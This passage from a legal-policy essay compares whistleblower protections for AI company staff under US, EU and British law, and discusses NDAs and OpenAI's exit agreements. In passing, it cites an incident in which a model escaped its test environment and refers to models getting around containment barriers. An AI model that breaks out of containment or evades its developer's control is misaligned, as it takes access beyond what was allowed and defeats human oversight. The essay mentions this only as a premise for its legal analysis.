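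A more basic problem is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law contains it. They argue that it requires employees to show both that a danger exists and that the company responded inadequately. An employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and claim that the employee is not protected. Courts would need years to decide what "appropriately" means.

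The objection is sound but probably overstates the burden, since under the reasonable-belief standard she would not have to prove that the response was actually inadequate. The phrase may also give companies some assurance that staff will not call in the government at once about a danger the company is already fixing. But the dispute in AI companies is usually about whether the fix is good enough. The engineer's manager has looked at the safeguards and thinks they are appropriate. A statute that includes that word would require a court to settle their disagreement. Deleting it, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would leave only the question of whether she reasonably saw a danger.

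Gitau and colleagues also identify people the bill would not cover. Outside evaluators often test a model under a partnership with the developer, without an employment contract or payment. They may see that the company has reported only its favourable results, but because they do not work for the company, the bill might give them no claim against it.

Congress made the same mistake in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud against shareholders. According to figures that Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy cited in 2010, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries that year, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered contractors' employees.

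The bill is also limited to violations of federal law. An employee who reported that her company had broken SB 53 would have no federal claim on that ground, although the Whistleblower Protection Act does not distinguish between federal and state law for government staff. Since the states have so far written most American AI law, the bill leaves out many of the violations an AI employee is likely to see.

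### The defence bill and the threat to state law

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Few will pass on their own, so in June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same whistleblower protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed that bill every year since 1961 and now often includes AI policy in it. The 2026 version, for example, set up a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, according to LawAI.

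The amendment can protect employees only if it is in the version of the 2027 defence bill that both chambers pass and the President signs. Neither step had happened by 8 December 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee released its final 4,110-page text (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The Senate wanted to combine the bill with a measure to fund the government past 11 December, but disputes over Iran and military spending stood in the way (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

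Grassley's separate bill will also lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect state laws to keep differing but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

A federal standard could also remove some of employees' current protection. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It contains whistleblower protections, and Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward but rank Grassley's bill above it. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft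 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Pre-emption of this kind could weaken an employee's position even if it left whistleblower statutes alone. Section 1102.5 is a general employment law and would probably survive. But if Congress overrode SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, breaking the framework would no longer be illegal, and an employee could no longer report it as a violation. The administrator would then lose his best argument. Whether he was worse off overall would depend on how well the new federal law protected reports of dangers that break no law.

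The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no separate part for the Great American AI Act. None of its nine divisions, which cover subjects such as intelligence, water and forests, is devoted to AI, though the last is headed "Other Matters" and the defence titles contain some AI provisions. The bill had not become law by 8 December, so it had pre-empted nothing. The executive branch has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

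Two other proposals would change what counts as a violation or who could report one. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing AI models to that bill. If federal law required secure test environments, the administrator could report an insecure one as a clear violation of the law. The other proposal, a bill from October 2026, concerns disclosures about companies the Federal Trade Commission regulates. The agency polices unfair and deceptive practices, so the bill would probably be more useful to someone whose company had misled the public about its tests than to someone who only feared a danger.

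### What courts mean by "substantial and specific"

Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades in cases about federal employees. The leading case is that of Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. The government dismissed her after she told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers and linked the shortage to a rise in traffic accidents on a parkway near the capital.

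In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many of these cases, said judges should consider how likely the harm is and how soon it may happen to decide whether a danger is specific. They should consider how bad the harm would be to decide whether the danger is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. In 2010 the court held that the law protected Chambers's warning about traffic safety, and she returned to her post the following year.

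Traffic accidents are far less serious than a catastrophe, so the case supports Sayidali and colleagues' claim that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. It is less helpful on how likely the danger must be, because Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the same court had ruled against a prison psychologist who was worried about the arrangements for suicidal inmates, because it considered the danger too speculative.

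AI staff will often be closer to the psychologist's position. Before the Hugging Face incident, a company could have told a court that no model had ever escaped in this way and that the administrator was guessing. That argument would be much weaker now. The first person to foresee a new kind of accident therefore has the least protection under this test, though their warning may be the most valuable. Results from testing the model help, because an employee who can show that it has already got around one barrier is not just guessing.

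### The administrator's report under each law

The administrator's case comes out differently under each statute.

| Law | What he needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law | Protected if the weak test environment breaches the company's published framework; otherwise probably not |
| California, SB 53 | A job managing the listed risks, and a possible catastrophe or a breach of SB 53 | Doubtful on both points, unless he can show a breach |
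| Federal contractors' law | An employer with a federal contract, and a report to a listed recipient | Doubtful if the agency does not oversee the contract |
| New York, section 740 (if he worked there) | Reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Good if a breakout could endanger people; weaker if it threatened only data or money |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (if passed) | Reasonable belief that the company had not responded appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Good, unless the company's response was reasonable or the agency is not a permitted recipient |

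Under SB 53, the first obstacle is his job. He could argue that keeping a model contained helps manage the risk of losing control of it, but the company could argue that he only maintains computers. The engineer who runs the tests would not have this problem, though she may know less about how secure the test environment is. The second obstacle is the size of the danger. A model that broke into another company's servers would have evaded its developer's control, as the definition requires, but the break-in could be serious without injuring anyone or costing a billion dollars. He would have to argue that a model capable of this could do something far worse.

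The New York statute sets no minimum number of victims, but it requires a danger to "public health or safety", and a company could argue that stolen data harms neither. An employee would have a good answer if the model could reach a hospital or a power station. The federal bill also covers national security, which better fits a model with strong hacking skills.

Whether he is protected could also depend on which agency he chooses. SB 53 allows a report to any "federal authority", which would include a body that tests AI models but has no power to make rules. The federal bill refers to a "regulatory or law enforcement agency", and a testing body might be neither. If so, he would have to take his technical concern to the Attorney General or a member of Congress, who may have nobody able to assess it. Congress could solve this by naming the technical body in the statute.

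The result would change again if he refused to run the next test. New York protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity he reasonably believes is dangerous. California protects a refusal only when the activity would break a law. The federal bill does not protect refusals, as Gitau and colleagues point out, so it would protect him if he reported the test but not if he refused to run it.

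### How much danger should the law require?

A high threshold like SB 53's makes it harder for an employee to use a vague worry as an excuse for passing on secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain its rival's weights by hiring one of the rival's employees. The high threshold also had a political advantage. LawAI thinks the drafters of SB 53 were trying to minimise controversy, and the bill won approval from some prominent opponents of an earlier, stricter California proposal.

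But the high threshold also leaves out people with good reason to speak. An employee who reported that a model could help a terrorist kill 40 people would fall outside the definition, even though that is a serious danger by any ordinary standard. And an employee whose protection depends on foreseeing more than 50 casualties has a reason to describe the problem in the most alarming terms, when a sober account of what the tests found would be more useful to an official.

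Critics usually object that a lower threshold invites speculative reports. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, think the words "substantial and specific" would probably exclude highly speculative fears about the future, and the court decisions support this reading. They also stress that the bill protects only reports made to officials or within the company, so a mistaken report does not make secrets public. They add that the bill requires only that companies not retaliate.

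The second reply is more convincing because it does not depend on how a judge would rate the danger. If a report goes in confidence to an agency that can store it safely, a mistaken one takes up some official time and perhaps leads to an awkward inquiry. LawAI therefore suggests that lawmakers who worry about trade secrets keep the lower threshold but limit the recipients to a designated government office. This would suit the engineer and the administrator, who both want someone competent to look at their evidence before anything happens. It would not help an employee whose report the agency ignores, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

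## Who may be told, and in what order? European Union and British law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive and a 1998 British law already contain the kind of rule on public disclosure that Gitau and colleagues want in American law. Both let staff go to certain authorities without telling their employer first, but set stricter conditions for going to a journalist.

Each member state had to write the Directive into national law by 17 December 2021, so an engineer in Paris would rely on the French law that implements it. States may protect whistleblowers more than the Directive requires, but not less.

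### What the Directive requires

Article 4 of the European Union's directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and subcontractors' staff, as well as people who have left and applicants who learned of a breach while applying. Their role makes no difference, so an administrator who maintains the test computers would qualify on the same terms as an engineer who runs the tests.

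The Directive also covers information about another organisation that a person deals with through work. An outside evaluator could therefore qualify, whereas the American federal bill might leave them without a claim. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of their connection with the whistleblower.

To be protected under Article 6 of the Directive, an employee must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported, that her information was true and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. She remains protected if she was reasonably mistaken about either. This helps AI staff, who are seldom lawyers and have to apply new rules that no court has interpreted. The Directive protects reports of reasonable suspicions but not of unsubstantiated rumours. Under a recital, her motives are irrelevant, whereas the Strasbourg Court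 takes them into account.

Article 7 requires states to encourage staff to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and they see no risk of retaliation. Staff do not have to do so, because Article 10 lets them report to an authority either directly or after an internal report. They may do both on the same day. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. An authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

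**Telling the public.** Article 15 protects a public disclosure in either of two situations:

1. She has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and no appropriate action followed within the time limit.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that a report to an authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success.

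An engineer with two weeks before a release cannot wait three months, so she would have to rely on the article's provision for danger. Unlike Tshwane Principle 40, the article requires only reasonable grounds to think that the danger may be imminent. The company could still argue that any attack was years away, but the article gives "a risk of irreversible damage" as an example of such a danger, which describes a biological weapon well.

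An engineer's fear that her managers will punish her for complaining internally would not justify going to a newspaper instead of the authority, because the exception for retaliation concerns reports to an authority. She also cannot go public just because the authority disagreed with her. According to a recital of the European Union's directive, objective criteria determine whether the authority's response was appropriate, and closing a case because the breach was clearly minor can be appropriate.

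If the company punishes her and she sues, Article 21 requires her to prove only that she made the report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under SB 53, by contrast, she would first have to show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment.

Article 21 also releases a whistleblower from liability for breaking a duty of secrecy, under the same necessity test that applies to trade secrets. Member states must provide interim relief and "full compensation" for the damage she suffers. An AI employee could argue that this compensation covers lost shares, though the details depend on national law.

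### How the AI Act came under the Directive

The Directive applies only to breaches of EU law in listed fields, and AI was not one of them in 2019. The EU's AI Act later extended the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces this one-sentence provision.

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that, until then, the Directive did not automatically protect someone who reported a breach of the Act. Some reports could still qualify because they concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

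The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, a few weeks before that date, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left Article 87 and its starting date unchanged, but postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until those requirements apply, an employee who finds that a system doesn't meet them will struggle to show a breach.

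The postponement did not affect the rules on general-purpose models, which matter more to staff at frontier developers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, began enforcing those rules on 2 August 2026.

### When does a danger become a breach?

Unlike New York's law, the Directive does not cover a report of danger, however serious, unless there is also a breach. Even someone who reports conduct that only defeats a rule's purpose has to identify the rule.

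For the most advanced models, the AI Act often gives employees a legal breach to report. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of models that may pose "systemic risks" must address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A developer that did nothing after learning that its model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon would probably be in breach of the Act, even though no law bans such a model. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which explains the Act, gives the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55.

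These duties could also help the employee whose chatbot gave slanted answers about an election, who could report a failure to address harmful manipulation.

The engineer's case is less clear, because her managers consider the safeguards good enough. Article 55 requires a developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to eliminate them, so a defensible decision to release may not be a breach. But she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it is. Although the release is two weeks away, the protection also covers reports of breaches that are very likely to occur.

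These rules do not cover every danger. The AI Act imposes no systemic-risk duties for less capable models. It also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Directive does not change national rules on classified information, which could leave much of what staff learn on defence contracts unprotected.

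A member state can close the gap by protecting more than the Directive requires. France's whistleblower law, known as Sapin II, covers a threat or harm to the general interest as well as breaches of law, so it could protect an engineer in Paris who reported a dangerous but lawful release. She would not be protected in a country that had copied only the Directive's list.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

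The Directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, which makes the AI Office a permitted recipient. In November 2025, the Office launched the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to developers of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the Office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

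According to Pingen, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether the case falls under its powers. It will describe its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Fourteen working days is nearly three weeks, so the engineer's company could release the model before she learned whether she had contacted the right office. Officials may act faster in an emergency, but the tool does not guarantee this.

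Anonymity also has limits. If only three people had seen a test result, the company could probably guess which of them had reported it. The Directive protects an anonymous whistleblower if the company later identifies her and her report met the usual conditions.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, tells them they do not need definite proof of a violation. The officials who receive a report must be able to interpret it. The AI Office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, and the Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, though the amount still depends on the budget.

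The engineer in San Francisco could probably use the tool, since the Commission defines its users by their connection to a developer, not by where they live. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Directive protects people whose working relationship is governed by EU law, and hers is not. SB 53 would not protect her report either, because its list of recipients includes no foreign authority. AIWI notes that American staff who report to the AI Office may have protection under the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, but only if they follow a separate procedure.

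### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain left the European Union before the Directive's deadline and did not implement it. Staff in London, where Google DeepMind is based, rely instead on the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which added a part on protected disclosures to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Parliament passed the 1998 Act after a series of scandals and disasters in the 1980s and 1990s. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), staff in many of these cases had known of serious irregularities but were afraid to speak up.

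A worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed kinds of failure. FCA's *protected disclosure*, an entry in the British financial regulator's handbook, lists crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, miscarriages of justice and "the putting of the health and safety of an individual in danger". The law also covers environmental damage and deliberately concealing information about any of these failures.

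The category of danger to health and safety requires no illegal act. Various American laws require the danger to be substantial, specific or catastrophic, but this category does not. An engineer in London could therefore report a lawful release that might help someone make a biological weapon. She would find it harder to use this category for a danger only to data or money.

Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, the conditions become stricter as the information goes further from the employer:

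- **Her employer.** She needs nothing beyond the reasonable belief described above.
- **A lawyer.** She only has to be seeking legal advice. An engineer who fears that her NDA forbids her to show a lawyer the results can therefore do so safely.
- **A prescribed person**, meaning a regulator or other recipient on an official list. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that recipient's remit and that her information is substantially true.
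- **Anyone else, including a journalist.** She must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. She must also meet one of three further conditions: she has already told her employer or a prescribed person; she reasonably believes her employer would punish her for doing so; or there is no prescribed person and she reasonably believes her employer would hide or destroy the evidence. Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances.

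If the failure is "exceptionally serious", the three further conditions fall away, but the rest remain.

British law protects fewer people than the Directive. It covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not volunteers or job applicants. It also has no general presumption that a dismissal after a disclosure was retaliation. A grudge against the employer does not remove protection, but according to MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?*, a tribunal can cut the award by up to 25 percent for bad faith. According to the same guide, the law does not protect someone who only threatens to make a disclosure, so an engineer who threatened to call a newspaper unless her company delayed a release might not be protected.

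On 12 October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade invited views on the whole whistleblowing framework and on a plan for the Serious Fraud Office to reward people who report economic crime (*Whistleblowing*, 2026). According to Hodge (2026, *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes*), rewards would go to people whose information leads to a corporate conviction. Lawyers have warned that this could backfire (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *'Moral hazard'*). The rewards might attract an employee whose company had defrauded investors about its model, but they would offer nothing to someone who reported a dangerous but legal model. The review of the wider framework is therefore more important for AI staff.

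### One withheld result, in Paris and in London

Suppose a company sells an advanced model across Europe. After the release, two of its researchers, one in Paris and one in London, run a test and find that the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Their managers leave the result out of the company's risk assessment and tell both researchers to keep quiet. Each researcher considers going to a regulator first and, if that fails, to a journalist.

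The Paris researcher can send the result to the AI Office at once. She has good grounds to believe that the company has failed to address a systemic risk, and the Directive also covers attempts to conceal a breach. Her case is stronger than that of the engineer whose managers openly considered the results and disagreed with her.

British law covers both the danger the London researcher wants to report and its concealment. Her difficulty is finding a regulator, because Britain has none with general responsibility for AI models. The Health and Safety Executive is a prescribed person for dangers to the public that arise from people's work, so she could reasonably argue that her report belongs there, but it usually deals with workplace safety. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and would understand the result much better. However, unless the government has put the Institute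 on the official list of prescribed persons, a report to it has to meet the same conditions as one to a journalist. The same is probably true of a report to the AI Office in Brussels, so she could have different protection from someone covered by EU law who sent that office the same document.

Their positions also differ if they go to a journalist.

| Situation | Paris researcher, under the Directive | London researcher |
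|---|---|---|
| The regulator has done nothing | Protected after three months, or six in justified cases | No fixed wait; a tribunal asks what the regulator did or should have done |
| She fears her managers | Not enough, because she can go to the AI Office | Meets one of the three further conditions, if she reasonably believes they would punish her |
| The danger is urgent | Protected if she has reasonable grounds to believe it may be imminent or manifest | Protected if the failure was exceptionally serious and going to the press was reasonable |
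| The newspaper pays her | Her motive is irrelevant, though French law excludes people who receive direct payment | Probably loses protection |

The London researcher may be able to go to the press sooner, but she will find it harder to predict how a tribunal will judge her. The tribunal decides whether her disclosure was reasonable by considering whom she told, how serious the failure was, whether she broke a confidence the company owed to someone else, and whether she followed the company's own procedure. Several of these factors resemble the Guja criteria. British law sets fixed conditions for reports to an employer or a regulator, and when the information goes further, the tribunal also weighs the circumstances.

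The Paris researcher can work out more of her position in advance, but not all of it, because "appropriate action" and "manifest danger" are both open to argument. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, member states have also implemented the rule on public disclosure differently, often with restrictions that make such disclosure a last resort. She would need to check France's version of the rule before calling anyone.

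### Should staff have to report internally first?

Neither the Directive nor the British Act requires staff to tell their employer before they tell a regulator. Some employers would prefer such a rule, and a recital of the Directive gives the best reason for it: information should quickly reach the people closest to the problem, who are most able to fix it. At an AI company, a manager can postpone a release in an afternoon, while the AI Office may need weeks to confirm that it has the power to act. Colleagues can also correct mistakes, since they might know, for example, that the researchers had tested a version without the safeguards that customers get. Reporting internally also puts no trade secrets at risk.

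All of this assumes that the managers do not know about the problem, or would act if they knew. In the example, they know about the result and have told the researchers to keep quiet, so another internal complaint would mainly show them who was likely to go to a regulator. According to the Directive's recitals, an authority may be better placed to act when the person ultimately responsible is involved in the breach, when someone may destroy evidence, or when the matter is urgent.

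A law could require internal reporting and make exceptions for these cases. An employee would have to judge, before speaking, whether an exception applied to her, and she could lose her protection if a court later disagreed. France's 2016 law generally required staff to go to their employer first, but the French parliament removed the requirement in 2022 when it implemented the Directive.

The recitals also cite studies in which most whistleblowers reported internally, but the recitals give no figures. Supporters of internal channels can use this as evidence that the channels work, but it also weakens the argument for making their use compulsory. If most people report to their employer by choice, a compulsory rule mainly affects those who chose not to, and many of them probably had a reason.

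The Directive lets member states allow their authorities to close minor or repetitive cases and to put serious ones first. This deals with the possible objection from companies that regulators would receive too many half-understood complaints. The need to protect secrets does not justify requiring employees to report internally first either, because authorities must keep reports confidential. It better supports setting conditions on disclosures to the press, as both laws do.

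When time is short, an employee may do best to tell the company and the authority on the same day. The managers can still delay the release, and if they do not, officials already have the evidence. But the managers will easily guess who contacted the authority. If they then dismissed an engineer in Paris, the Directive's presumption of retaliation would help her. An engineer in London would have to find a prescribed person whose remit covers the danger, and might then have to explain the test results to officials who do not work on AI.

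## Can a contract stop an employee from speaking?

An employee's disclosure can meet every legal condition for protection even if she has signed a contract that appears to forbid it. The Tshwane Principles would void any agreement to give up the protection. The European Court of Human Rights treats a signed duty of confidentiality as relevant but not decisive. Someone who thinks confidentiality should normally prevail would enforce the contract.

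LawAI explains that under American law, mentally competent adults can usually sign away any right, unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Employees can refuse to sign, but very few seriously consider quitting over the paperwork on their first day.

### The terms AI staff sign

Staff commonly sign an NDA when they join. It can define confidential information far more broadly than trade secret law does, covering almost anything the company has not published. According to LawAI, a company that does not want to stop whistleblowers may still choose a very broad NDA as a precaution. Staff then cannot tell which information they may discuss.

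A non-disparagement clause often appears in the separation agreement that a company offers a departing employee. It forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that is true and based only on public facts. The clause therefore binds former employees, who would otherwise be the freest to talk because they no longer have a job to lose. Some agreements also forbid signers to reveal that the agreement exists, so outsiders may assume that a silent former employee has nothing to say.

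Shares give a company another way to deter criticism. They vest, or become the employee's own, over several years, but a contract can let the company cancel vested shares if a departing employee refuses to sign a release or later breaks it. Even shares that are safe from cancellation may be hard to sell. A private company's shares have no open market, so staff usually wait for a sale organised by the company, which may control who takes part. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employee could have several times her salary tied up in such shares. If the company lists on a stock exchange, it loses most of its control over sales once any initial ban on selling ends.

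An employment contract may also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a court. The proceedings are usually confidential, so a colleague with the same complaint may never hear about the case.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI combined several of these terms in its exit documents. Business Insider reported that the language had been standard since 2019. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed it in Vox in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that the agreement banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to sign or lose their equity.

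Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, risking vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. He kept his freedom to criticise the company and later signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for OpenAI's decision to back down, and say the law offered him "scant protection".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision a mistake and said he had not known about it. But Gizmodo reported that he had signed some of the documents containing the equity terms. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Neither the signatures nor the allegation establishes what Altman knew, since people sign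 documents they have not read closely and Markov worked for a competitor.

According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), OpenAI sent former employees a memo on 23 May 2024 promising not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release people from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. Mutual clauses usually result from negotiation, so the people still bound may include senior staff, who had the most bargaining power and perhaps know the most.

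According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements had prevented hundreds of former employees from criticising the company, and many current employees had not realised this. After the memo, few people publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them from the agreements, so outsiders could not easily tell who was free to speak.

One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* dates their letter to 1 July 2024. Their law firm, in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), listed four alleged violations:

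- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The letter asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill, asked Altman in August 2024 how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. As of May 2026, the SEC had brought no public case against OpenAI over the agreements.

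### What the companies promise now

Under OpenAI's (2026) Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without first notifying the company. The policy covers both employees and contractors, and it applies to any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society. It is therefore broader than SB 53, under which the concern must involve a possible catastrophe or a breach of the law. The policy also prohibits retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct, whom the federal bill would leave unprotected.

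OpenAI's policy allows much less freedom to talk to the press. Its examples of misconduct include media leaks, and it has no general exception for safety warnings. When OpenAI (2026) published the policy, it added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. The main text does not mention non-disparagement, so former staff have to rely on the company's 2024 promises on that point.

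A European appendix makes the legal protection for public disclosures sound broader than it is. It suggests that staff may go public if they reported a concern internally and the company took no appropriate action. To qualify on this ground under the Whistleblower Directive, the employee must also have reported to an authority. Someone who relied on the appendix could lose her protection unless national law was more generous or another exception applied.

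AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier company has published. The policy grew from three pages to thirteen, and AIWI counts eight of its own thirteen recommendations as at least partly met. But AIWI warns that a company's policy does not create rights a court will enforce unless the policy says so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them.

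Following the advice to raise concerns internally first also carries a legal risk. AIWI points to a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover someone who reports inside the company but not to the SEC.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. In 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed such terms was now free to say so. Anthropic was removing the terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. Like OpenAI, it made an exception for mutual agreements, which it would continue to honour.

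Anthropic made a firmer commitment in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages serious risks. It promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. A company can change such a promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A departing employee should therefore check the current version and get the promise written into her own agreement.

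Anthropic's published rules on reporting are narrower than OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy. The company has since published one, but AIWI notes that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published a policy. These companies may have good internal rules, but job applicants cannot compare them.

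### Legal limits on these terms

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can violate the rule without making any threat.

The SEC can find that a contract unlawfully discourages reporting even if it knows of nobody who stayed silent because of it, as it did in *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). About 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer signed separation agreements to get severance pay. The agreements expressly allowed them to report to the SEC and other agencies, but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC found a violation because this term removed an incentive to report, although it knew of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it. Foot Locker settled without admitting the findings and paid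 $148,000, or about $1,000 for each agreement.

The rule also applies to private companies, which matters because many AI developers are privately held. The SEC (2023) announced that Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, would pay $225,000 over a similar waiver. Penalties can be much larger, and J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million for impeding hundreds of its clients from reporting (SEC, 2024). But the Foot Locker penalty was about a quarter of the reported median yearly pay of an engineer at Anthropic, so it would be negligible for a leading AI company.

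Lawyers disagree about how actively the SEC will enforce the rule. Regulatory Oversight calls the Foot Locker order the first of its kind under the current chair, Paul Atkins, and a sign of continuity. The law firm Debevoise, quoted in *SEC Enforcement* (2026), thinks the agency may bring fewer cases and focus on clear violations.

Other laws deal with waivers of whistleblower rights more directly. A draft of California's SB 53 prohibited any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented whistleblowing. LawAI criticised the draft for not mentioning contracts, because it might not have covered an individual NDA, and the legislature added contracts to the final text. The change helps only the risk staff whom SB 53 covers. Everyone else in California relies on Section 1102.5, which still has the older wording, so a systems administrator with an individually negotiated NDA may have to argue that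 the NDA violates public policy.

The table shows what each rule does to a contract and which disclosures benefit.

| Rule | Effect on the contract | Disclosures it keeps open |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Using a term that impedes reports is itself a violation | Reports to the SEC about possible securities violations |
| SB 53 | A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents the disclosure | Covered staff's reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company |
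| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (if passed) | No contract can waive the rights, and no one can agree in advance to arbitrate | Reports within the company, to agencies and to Congress |
| Whistleblower Directive, Article 24 | No agreement can waive or limit the rights, including an advance agreement to arbitrate | Internal and external reports, and public disclosures that meet the Directive's conditions |
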